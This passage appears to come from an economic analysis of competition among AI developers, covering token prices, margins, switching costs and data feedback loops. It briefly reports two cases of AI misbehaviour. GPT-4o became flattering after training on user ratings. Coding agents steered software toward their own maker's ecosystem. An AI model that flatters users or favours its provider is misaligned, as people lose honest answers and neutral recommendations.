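One study found that the lowest price of a model able to match GPT-4's score fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. By comparison, the price of a long-distance phone call fell by about 90% in the 15 years after deregulation in the 1990s.

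The thousandfold fall is compatible with the OECD's 80% fall. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model at one fixed level of capability, while the OECD's figure is an aggregate for language models and starts in 2024, when prices were already falling steeply. The thousandfold figure may also overstate the fall, since a cheap model that saw benchmark questions during training can match GPT-4's score without being as useful. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which is closer to the OECD's rate.

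| Price | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model with GPT-4's score | about two years | −97% |
| Language models, adjusted for quality | Jan 2024 to Apr 2026 | about −50% |
| Economy models | 2020 to 2026 | −47% |
| Mid-tier models | 2020 to 2026 | −36% |
| Average price paid on OpenRouter | 2025 | roughly zero |

The average price paid stayed flat because customers used the savings to buy better models. Throughout 2025 they paid about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while the median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Closed models mostly kept their launch price for as long as they were sold, and their successors often launched at a similar price. Prices have therefore collapsed mostly for old capabilities, and a developer that keeps improving its models has been able to keep charging about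 the same.

Prices can also fall without margins shrinking. The 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, keeps the thousandfold estimate and gives three causes for the fall. Better training produces equally capable models with fewer parameters, better hardware and software make each model cheaper to run, and competition pushes prices down. asator quotes the passage in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The first two causes reduce the serving cost c, so they would lower prices even if every seller kept its margin.

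### Late-2026 list prices

The prices in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. OpenAI's page gives only a half-price rate for GPT-6 Luna, so the standard price comes from the vendor Yotta Labs (2026). DeepSeek's prices took effect on August 16.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
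|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon (Google) | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak to peak | $0.66 to $1.32 | $1.98 to $3.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | $0.25 | $1.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak to peak | $0.22 to $0.44 | $0.66 to $1.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 |

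Many customers pay less than this. Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens for input that the system has already stored, and agents constantly reread the same material. This is probably one reason American enterprises in the Menlo survey paid an average of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models.

Price competition has been much harsher among the cheapest models than among the best. In July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model by roughly 80%, its mid-range model by 20% and its best model not at all, as it faced pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. The cheapest model's output price fell from about $6 to $1.20, and its successor launched in September at $0.50. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra that month at $50, which Yotta Labs describes as double the list price of the previous flagship.

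Prices at the top have fallen a little since then, with Anthropic and OpenAI both going from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40. Bertrand's model predicts matching prices, but one would also expect them from two firms that watch each other and would rather avoid a price war. Google's Argon and Carbon doubled in price on December 1, when a promotion ended.

### Are models a commodity?

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, such as wheat of a given grade. People who expect AI models to become commodities often conclude that no developer can dominate. The argument runs roughly like this:

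1. Models with the same capability are interchangeable.
2. Customers therefore buy whichever is cheapest.
3. Sellers therefore cut prices until they only just cover the cost of serving.
4. No seller can then earn enough to pull away from the others, so none will dominate.

The low market share of open-weight models is evidence against the claim that equally capable models are interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found that an open-weight model cost about 90% less than a closed one with the same benchmark score. Yet open-weight models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in both January and December 2025. (Their share peaked at 45% in August in the paper's data, although its introduction puts the share consistently below 30%.) The blogger whoisnnamdi argues in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that price competition should have closed the gap if customers cared only about measured intelligence.

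Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The benchmarks may miss real differences in capability, or customers may care about brand, privacy and support. Either way, customers don't treat the products as identical.

The argument is stronger for undemanding tasks. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimization, and most tokens on the platform went to models well below the frontier. Ten models may all be good enough for a translation job, which gives customers a strong reason to choose the cheapest.

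The price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, can show whether customers simply buy whichever model is cheapest. In Bertrand's model, a seller's elasticity is infinite, since a one-cent discount wins every customer. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11 from day-to-day price differences between companies that host the same open-weight model and so sell nearly identical products.

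An elasticity of 1.11 is remarkably low, perhaps too low to be a good guide to the long run. It implies that a seller would maximise profit with a margin of 1/1.11, or 90% of the price, and it's hard to believe that companies hosting a free model could keep that up. Many customers probably don't react to a price change within a day but would over several months. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks a host automatically unless the customer chooses one. Still, hosts charged very different prices for the same model, so competition hadn't produced a single market price even there.

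Developers' accounts show prices well above the cost of serving, whereas Bertrand's model predicts a margin near zero. Anthropic's margin over that cost was about 85% in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, rose from 33% to 39% in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. TechSpot puts OpenAI's direct costs for 2025 at $7.5 billion, which would make that year's gross margin about 43%, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions of direct costs.

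Prices don't yet cover the developers' total costs. OpenAI's operating loss, which includes research, marketing and staff costs, more than doubled from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion. Pejic reports that OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, which implies that OpenAI lost about $13.6 billion on revenue of $10 billion.

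Anthropic's own operating loss that quarter was $567 million, or 3% of revenue. Sacra also gives adjusted operating margins of 19% for the second quarter and 15% for the third, but these exclude stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts Anthropic's net loss for 2025 at almost $42 billion. That is nine times the year's revenue, so it probably consists largely of accounting charges. OpenAI's $21.3 billion net loss in the first quarter of 2026 included a $12.4 billion non-cash charge from revaluing investors' rights.

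These results come from companies that have considerable power over their prices and spend enormous sums on research. Some of that spending goes to models they haven't started selling, so a quarterly loss doesn't prove that today's prices are too low. It does mean that they couldn't afford a price war without outside money.

### Why harsher price competition leaves fewer firms

Even if the first three steps of the commodity argument were true, it wouldn't follow that no firm will dominate. If prices only just cover the cost of serving models, no firm recovers the cost of research, and firms leave until the remaining ones can charge more.

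Sutton worked this out for markets in general in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. Write m(n) for the share of revenue that firms keep after serving costs when there are n of them. Each firm then keeps m(n) × S/n, and entry stops, as before, when that equals F:

n = m(n) × S/F

Harsher price competition lowers m for any given number of firms, so the market supports fewer firms. The earlier formula, √(S/F), is the special case m = 1/n. With the earlier illustrative figures (S = $108 billion and F = $19.4 billion), the number of firms depends heavily on the type of competition.

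| Margin over serving cost | Firms the market can support |
|---|---|
| 85%, however many firms there are | 4.7 |
| 1/n (Cournot) | 2.4 |
| 39%, OpenAI's gross margin in early 2026 | 2.2 |
| Zero as soon as there are two firms (Bertrand) | 1 |

In the short run, a price war may also reduce S. When prices fall, total spending stays the same if the elasticity of demand is one and shrinks if it is lower. Demirer and colleagues reason that the elasticity for the whole market must be well below their estimate of 1.11, because that estimate includes customers switching between hosts. A general price cut would then reduce developers' combined revenue, at least until customers found new uses for cheaper tokens, as they have often done over several years.

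Britain provided a test of Sutton's prediction. A 1956 law led to the end of price-fixing agreements in much of British industry. The economist George Symeonidis later found that concentration rose in the industries that had been fixing prices, compared with those that hadn't.

AI might differ because F isn't fixed. Developers with thinner margins could spend less on research, which would leave room for more of them. They could also specialise, so that customers had fewer direct substitutes. But a developer that cuts research while its rivals don't falls behind, and Google could use its other profits to keep funding research. A price war would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic long before it forced Google out.

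So falling prices aren't evidence against eventual concentration, whatever their cause. Cheaper serving can lower prices without changing the number of firms, since c cancels out of the formula, but shrinking margins reduce the number of firms the market can support. A competition authority that watched only prices might take them as a sign of healthy competition shortly before several developers went out of business.

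### Better evidence than prices

Lasting profits at several frontier developers would be much better evidence against concentration. The profits would have to come from selling AI, remain after subtracting research and stock-based pay, and continue for a few years without help from a parent company or new investors. Anthropic is close to meeting these conditions, and OpenAI is a long way off. Google bundles AI with its other products, which makes its AI profits hard to judge from outside.

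New developers that reach the frontier and stay there would also count. So far, entry has been easiest where fixed costs are small. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and by then 75 developers had released open-weight models there. The number of developers with closed models had stayed at ten since April.

DeepSeek may be the most informative case. If it can pay for its next models from sales at the new, higher prices, the market has room for at least one more developer than the American companies' accounts suggest. If it has to keep raising money from investors, then investors were subsidizing its low prices, which could disappear when the funding runs out.

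## Switching costs, and how easily customers leave

Low prices help DeepSeek and similar rivals only if customers are willing to switch. A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by changing provider, in money, work or quality. If a move costs $2 million and saves $1 million a year, the customer breaks even only after two years, and by then several new models will have come out. High switching costs would let a leading developer keep its customers even if its product were worse or more expensive than its rivals'. In AI, few customers leave their provider, yet the leading provider keeps changing.

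### What holds customers in place

Some switching costs are contractual. If a company has promised one developer $5 million a year and moves the work elsewhere before the contract ends, it still owes the first developer while paying for the replacement.

Other switching costs are technical, and come from what the customer has built around a model. Prompts (written instructions) tuned for one model may work badly with another, so the customer has to test them again. Agents add to this work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that companies configure coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, give them permissions, and build them into the systems that test and release their software. A large enough saving can still justify switching. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several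 million dollars.

A chatbot's memory of its user creates a learned switching cost. One man interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, said he stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because its memory already included his love of birds, and teaching another chatbot about himself seemed like too much effort.

Finally, a model may come bundled with office software, a phone or a cloud account that the customer wants to keep. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of large companies preferred AI products from their established software suppliers when such products were available, and that Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading workplace chatbot. Bundling seems to matter less for API sales, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a paper on companies that use several developers' models. Bundling therefore helps Microsoft and Google mainly with office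 workers, and less with the software developers who buy most of the tokens.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

The economist Paul Klemperer developed the standard theory of switching costs in the 1980s. Suppose two developers sell equally good models, and each spends $2 to serve a million tokens. A customer will buy a million tokens this year and another million next year, and switching providers in between would cost the customer $1. Next year, the customer's provider can charge almost $3, because the rival can't profitably charge less than $2 and switching would add $1. Both developers anticipate this, so they compete for the customer until this year's price falls to $1. The customer pays about $4 over the two years, the same as without switching costs, but pays most of it in the second year.

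Switching costs weaken competition for existing customers and intensify it for new ones. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether a developer can charge the two groups different prices. If everyone pays the same list price, a developer with many existing customers gives up a lot of revenue by cutting it, while a small rival gives up little. The rival can then undercut the leader and win most of the new customers. Market growth also helps the rival, because it brings in buyers who haven't committed to any developer.

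But selling below cost in the first year takes money, so this kind of competition, like a price war, favours developers with rich investors or a profitable parent company.

### Few customers leave, but the leader changes

In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% hadn't changed models, and only 11% had changed provider. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. Menlo owns stakes in both Anthropic, which benefits if customers look loyal, and OpenRouter, which benefits if they like to switch.

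Companies were also adding providers. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies used or tested models from at least three developers. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* compares this with Menlo's 11% and concludes that companies add providers rather than replace them. The two surveys covered different kinds of companies, so the comparison is rough, but the conclusion is plausible.

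Demirer and colleagues found that the share of Azure customers using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, which suggests that they were mainly experimenting with the others. The Azure figures are weak evidence about loyalty to a developer, though, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI. A firm using two versions of GPT counted as using more than one model, but a firm that used one model on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere might not.

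OpenRouter's customers spread their use across developers much more. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that 70% of its accounts used at least two providers and that the average account used more than five models. This is unsurprising, since these customers chose a service designed for switching.

Leadership on OpenRouter changed repeatedly in 2025. Anthropic reached about 50% of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took the lead after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in August. None of the ten most-used models in December existed in February. xAI's rise was partly due to a promotion that temporarily offered its model for free, according to *State of AI* (2026), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz.

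New leaders didn't always take work away from old ones. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined daily use on OpenRouter around three launches in early 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew very quickly without a matching drop in use of any of the rival models Fradkin examined. The launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro had no obvious effect on rivals either, though Google was still rationing a free early version. Using data from a longer period, Demirer and colleagues found that demand for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 levelled off as Gemini 2.5 Pro grew. In a market growing this fast, a rival can lose a lot of future business without any visible drop in its current use.

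Fradkin also noticed that many customers stayed with Claude 3.7 even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million input tokens, against $3) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9%, against 60.4%). Technical switching costs probably don't explain this, because OpenRouter customers can often change models by changing a name in the settings. Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, or worked better with popular coding tools. Why customers stay matters for competition, because those who stay out of preference will leave when a rival suits them better, while high switching costs may keep customers from leaving.

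*State of AI* found some evidence that customers stay. Most people who tried a model soon stopped using it, but about 40% of those who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later. The study's explanation is that users tend to stay with the first model that solves a difficult task for them. It measured retention separately for each model, so a customer who moved from Claude 4 to its successor counted as lost, and loyalty to the developers was probably higher than 40%.

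### What customers have signed

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its customers can often leave with little notice. Kahn reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending and no right to cancel. These discounts resemble the low early prices Klemperer describes, which firms offer to attract customers who will later find it hard to leave.

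The results were modest by September. A company's remaining performance obligations are the contracted revenue it hasn't yet recorded. They combine payments received in advance with amounts due under contracts that customers can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Anthropic's obligations rose 28% between June and September, from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion, while its quarterly revenue rose 47%. The obligations were therefore equal to about 2.8 months of revenue in June but only 2.4 months in September.

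Some buyers have good reason to avoid long contracts. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) quotes Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks: "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space." Unless the discount is large, a long contract is a poor deal for a customer who expects another company to offer a better model next year.

### How growth hides lock-in

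The market leader can change without any customers leaving, if enough new spending goes to a competitor. Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on AI, $6 billion of it with developer A and $4 billion with developer B. B then releases a better model and wins 70% of all new spending. If the market triples in a year, A gets $6 billion of the $20 billion in new spending and B gets $14 billion. B now leads with $18 billion to A's $12 billion, although all of A's original customers have stayed and spend as much as before.

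More generally, let A start with a share a of the market and win a share w of new spending. If the market grows by g and a fraction x of A's existing business moves to B, then

A's new share = (a(1 − x) + gw) / (1 + g)

The table uses the same starting point (a = 0.6, w = 0.3).

| Part of A's existing business that moves to B | A's share if the market triples | A's share if the market grows 10% |
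|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% |
| 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 40% | 32% | 35% |

When the market triples, A loses the lead in every case, and its share is only 8 points higher with no switching than with heavy switching. When the market grows by 10%, the difference is 22 points, and B would need five years to overtake A if no customers switched. Changes of leader during a boom are therefore poor evidence that customers can leave easily.

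Menlo's estimates for 2025 fit this account. API spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, while OpenAI's share fell from 34% to 25%. Multiplying spending by share gives OpenAI sales of about $1.2 billion before and $2.1 billion after. This is only a rough check because the shares measure workloads, not dollars. Still, OpenAI could have lost the lead while its existing customers spent more.

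Similarly, ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell by about a third while its number of visits stayed roughly level. People often add a second chatbot without giving up the first. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey, found that 82% of 170 active users used at least two. Some do leave, however. Of the 21 respondents who had switched to Gemini, 18 had previously used ChatGPT as their main chatbot.

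Fast growth can also hide customers who leave. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Those who left count as zero in that total. If customers with 30% of the original spending had left, the rest would have reached the same 900% by spending about thirteen times as much as before. The figure therefore shows little about how many customers stayed.

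The third quarter of 2026 was a partial test of lock-in. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Dissatisfied customers may have sent new work elsewhere and left existing work where it was. But Anthropic estimates that price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, and growth of 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year. A real test of lock-in would need much slower growth. Whichever developer leads when growth slows that much may be able to keep its lead with a weaker model than it would need today.

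### Agents, memory and shared connections in 2026

Some technical switching costs have fallen. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI systems a common way to connect to outside tools and data. A company that connects its customer records through MCP can reuse most of that work with another developer's model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that MCP makes these connections easier to move, but that logins, user interfaces and tool-call formats still differ between providers.

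Large companies have also paid to make switching easier. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside models, and Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to work with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, as *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes. Such a system is expensive to build but makes each later switch cheaper. Smaller companies can get some of the same benefit from OpenRouter.

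The data an agent accumulates as it works is harder to move. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* lists stored memory and cached input as reasons to stay with a provider. Caching looks like a minor reason. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, rereading 500,000 cached tokens costs $0.10 and processing them afresh costs $4, so moving the job to a similarly priced rival would add a one-time cost of about $4.

Memory and hosted agents could do more to keep customers from leaving. Claude now keeps project files, memories and reusable instructions for recurring work, and Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs a customer's agents on Anthropic's systems and saves their working state between steps. A customer who leaves can copy the written instructions fairly easily but has to rebuild the environment the agents ran in.

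Export tools make it easier for ordinary users to move what a chatbot has learned about them to a competitor. ChatGPT and Claude both let people download their conversations, and a person can ask one chatbot to summarise what it remembers and paste the answer into another. That would probably have been enough for the man with the birds. These methods are less useful to a company whose agents depend on permissions, scheduled jobs and months of records.

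Agents can also create switching costs that nobody intended. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) tested which companies' services coding agents chose when writing software. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with Google's ecosystem in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.4 began with OpenAI's in 27%. After such a start, later files stayed in the same ecosystem 90% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 59% for GPT-5.4. Some of this persistence is ordinary consistency, since a human programmer who starts with one company's tools usually continues with them. The more capable model from each company favoured its maker less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, began with Google's ecosystem in 52% of runs.

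Coding agents can also make it easier to leave, because adapting a program to another company's API is a routine programming job. As that work takes less effort, more of the remaining switching cost will come from contracts, bundles and the records agents have built up.

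## User data, and whether more customers make a better model

If a developer can train on the records that make its customers reluctant to leave, those records could also help it win new customers. In a data feedback loop, more users yield more data, the data improves the product, and the better product draws more users. If the loop were strong enough, the developer with the most customers would keep gaining market share until it had no competitors left. In web search, where economists have studied the loop most closely, it exists but looks weak. For language models, it is probably weakest among business customers, who bring in most of the revenue, because developers don't normally train on the data those customers send them.

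### How a data loop differs from a network effect

A network effect is the value a user gets from other people using the same product. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, even if the telephone never improves. Korinek and Vipra point out that a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins. Economies of scale lower the average cost of a product that stays the same. Hovenkamp notes that a data loop resembles both network effects and economies of scale, because the product gets better as more people use it.

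The loop's strength depends on two links. Suppose 1% more users makes the product a% better, and each 1% of quality attracts b% more users. An initial gain of 1% then brings another ab%, which brings (ab)²%, and so on. The total is

1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab)

If ab is 0.5, the loop doubles any lead. If ab is 1 or more, the lead grows without limit. If either link is close to zero, the loop hardly matters, even if the other is strong.

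### Hagiu and Wright's model

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) provides the standard model. An incumbent and an entrant have the same cost of serving customers and compete on price in every period. A customer values a firm's product at s + f(N), where s is the product's value without any user data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has had customers to learn from, and f is its learning curve. Because winning customers improves the product in later periods, a firm may sell below cost to get them.

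The entrant (E) beats the incumbent (I) if

s_E + L_E ≥ s_I + L_I

where, for each firm,

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …]

L is an average of what learning will be worth if the firm wins from now on. Each later period counts for less, by an amount set by δ, a number between 0 and 1. So it matters what a firm can still learn, as well as what it already knows.

For example, suppose δ is 0.9 and the incumbent has learned everything it can, which adds $10 to its product's value. The entrant has no data.

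| How the entrant learns | L for the entrant | How much better its product must otherwise be |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 after one period | $9.00 | $1.00 |
| Up to $10 in ten equal steps | $5.86 | $4.14 |
| Up to $18 in ten equal steps | $10.55 | No better |

The third entrant gets more out of the same data, perhaps because it has a better algorithm, and it wins despite starting with no data, though it has to sell at a loss at first. Hagiu and Wright also assume that staying in the market costs nothing, which is far from true of frontier AI, so a real entrant would need patient investors.

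They distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for everyone, as data from drivers' phones improves traffic forecasts on Google Maps. In within-user learning, the product adapts to one person, as a smart thermostat does. Within-user learning makes that person reluctant to leave but doesn't help attract anyone new. The two together protect a leader best. Customers who expect to find a product hard to leave want to choose the one others will choose, because it will improve fastest. This creates a true network effect. A chatbot that remembers its user and also trains on everyone's conversations uses both kinds of learning.

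Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* explains when data fails to protect a market leader. A thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, so a rival's product soon catches up. Data that goes stale gives no lasting lead. Rivals can also copy an improvement they can see, or find a substitute for the data. Speech-recognition software once needed training on each user's voice, until developers trained general systems on existing recordings and many companies could offer them. Data protects a leader better when rare cases matter. A driver-assistance system that is 90% accurate is of little use, and the last few percentage points take far more driving data than the first 90.

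### What search engines gained from more data

Search engines use data on which results people click to improve their results. In *Scale Effects in Web Search* (2017), He, Kannan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, studied the logs of two search engines. Common queries get more clicks than rare ones, but they may be easier to answer, so the researchers followed about 18,000 new queries as data on them accumulated. Over the first thousand clicks, the click-through rate (the share of searches that lead to a click) rose by about two percentage points from about 70%. The researchers warn against dismissing this gain as small, because if a new search engine could reach 60% without any user data, two or three points would be a fair part of the gap between it and the leaders.

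*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a controlled experiment. In April 2020, shortly before announcing its closure, the small German search engine Cliqz repeatedly ran the same 5,000 queries using from 0.1% to 100% of its user data, without changing its algorithm. Human assessors rated the results for about 500 of the queries without knowing their source. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data and was similar to Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of traffic, quality was much worse than Google's and still improving when Cliqz used all its data.

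Another small search engine, in China, took some of its search suggestions from the market leader. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) found that clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6% when these were removed, in an experiment that Sen (2024) describes as covering more than 2.3 million users. Learning about individual users has an effect of similar size. In MSI's *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning*, personalised ranking raised clicks on the top result by 3.5%. The two kinds of learning also reinforce each other. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found that Yahoo learned faster across users when it had more data on each one.

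All of these studies measure only the first link, from data to quality. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the second, from quality to market share. The researchers used logs from Microsoft's Bing to calculate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They also ran an experiment with 2,354 internet users, paying some of them to switch to Bing. Putting Bing's results in reverse order reduced its market share by only 3.4 percentage points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Together, the two links amplified changes in market share by about 1%, so ab was roughly 0.01. The researchers call this part speculative because it rests on strong assumptions about the logs. Three of the five used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation.

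In their account, Google kept its lead mostly because people had never tried Bing. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to switch to Bing, a third kept it two weeks later, when they were free to switch back.

The Cliqz and Bing results are compatible if each doubling of data adds about the same amount of quality, as Allcott and colleagues found. A tiny search engine would have to double its data many times to match Google's, while Bing would need only a few doublings. Having less data would then be a serious obstacle for a newcomer but a much smaller one for a large rival, which is a reason to expect a few firms rather than one.

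The value of user data also affects what forced data sharing could achieve. Klein and colleagues consider sharing necessary for more competition in search, but probably not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues estimate that giving Google's data to Bing would leave Google's share unchanged at 88.9%. In Hagiu and Wright's model, sharing can hurt customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to offer low prices now.

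### Which conversations developers may train on

For a language model, the loop starts with what people type and how they respond to the answers. A developer's terms determine how much of this data it can use.

| Service | May the developer train on the content? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, and OpenAI's API | No, unless the organisation opts in |
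| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on these accounts | Yes, if the user allows it |
| Anthropic's commercial services | The consumer permission doesn't apply |

The ChatGPT rules come from OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training*, and the Claude rules from Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* and *Updates to our consumer terms*. Anthropic began asking users for permission to train on their data in autumn 2025. It keeps the data of users who agree for five years, and everyone else's for 30 days.

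By default, developers can train on little of the data from businesses that pay by use, even though these customers bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. They are also the customers most likely to send new work to whichever model is best. A better model is therefore fairly likely to attract more business use, but the data from that use does little to improve the model. Developers can train on consumers' data, but consumers are slower to change chatbots when a better one appears.

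The loop can also be slow. heise online's *Opt-out required* reports that Anthropic justified keeping user data for five years by saying that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. Developers probably use fresher data in the later stages of training, but if a conversation takes two years to affect a model, it won't protect the current leader in the meantime.

### What ratings, corrections and results add

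The simplest signal is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shows whether an answer pleased the user but not whether it was right. More user data made GPT-4o worse in April 2025, when OpenAI added these ratings to the signals it used to train an update. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI concluded that the ratings had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

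Corrections are more informative, because a user who rewrites an answer shows both what was wrong and how to fix it. Agents also produce data on the results of whole tasks, such as whether a program passed its tests and whether the customer kept it. Anthropic gave debugging sessions as an example of data that would improve later models at coding.

The clearest evidence that usage data improved a commercial product comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and each suggestion is quickly accepted or ignored. In September 2025 Cursor described training Tab on these responses. In a simple version of its method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score is

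0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to stay silent unless the chance is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted 28% more of those it made. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers got about as much help with fewer interruptions, which is a real improvement but a narrow one. The data also went to the company that made the editor. A frontier developer that sells its model through such a product may never see which answers people accepted.

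### What developers can use instead

User data protects a leader only if rivals can't get something as good elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra judged in 2024 that it wasn't the main source of improvement in language models. They describe synthetic data, which a model generates itself, as a way to substitute computing for data. It works best where a computer can check the answer. For example, a developer can take an old bug from a public program, have its model try to fix it thousands of times, and reward the attempts that pass the tests. The developer gets much the same signal as it would from a customer's debugging session.

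A developer can pay professionals to write tasks and marking schemes for work that a computer can't check. A set of legal exercises costs the same whether the developer has a hundred users or a million. When such tasks replace user data, they add to the fixed cost F, and the advantage shifts from developers with more users to developers with more money.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, goes further and argues that open and commercial sources already give developers the training data they need. The argument is convincing for code and mathematics, but free text is becoming harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Purchased tasks also can't fully replace real user requests, especially unusual ones that nobody would think to commission.

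Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, objects that counting datasets overlooks a growing source of market power, which is control over how future data arises and who can use it. Radsch argues that regulators also overlook this control when they examine one market at a time. The objection applies best to Google, which can gather data from search, email and phones that its rivals can't. But data from one product may be useless for another. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a startup whose software arranged meetings by email. Asked whether Google's huge archives were a threat, the founder said Google had no relevant data at all, because its archives contained no negotiations between an agent and a person.

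### ChatGPT had the users, and Claude won the businesses

Menlo estimates that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in enterprise API spending in 2025, although ChatGPT still had far more users than Claude in the middle of that year. This suggests that the number of users doesn't by itself determine a model's quality.

The timing suggests that Anthropic did not overtake OpenAI by having a better data loop from users who did more programming. OpenAI had already lost the lead by mid-2025, months before Anthropic's new terms allowed general training on consumers' chats and coding sessions. Anthropic therefore took the lead without the kind of data that OpenAI had in abundance. At least in business sales, other advantages could outweigh a very large lead in users.

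ChatGPT's data may still have helped OpenAI, which might have lost even more business without it. Billions of chats about homework and recipes may contain few examples of an agent repairing a large program. The case is also weak evidence about consumers, among whom ChatGPT still leads, although habit could explain that lead as easily as data.

It also doesn't rule out a stronger loop now that Anthropic leads in coding and can train on many of its users' sessions. But the early evidence is unfavourable. In the third quarter of 2026, about a year after the new terms took effect, Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's for a time.

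## AI-assisted research, and whether a lead grows or shrinks

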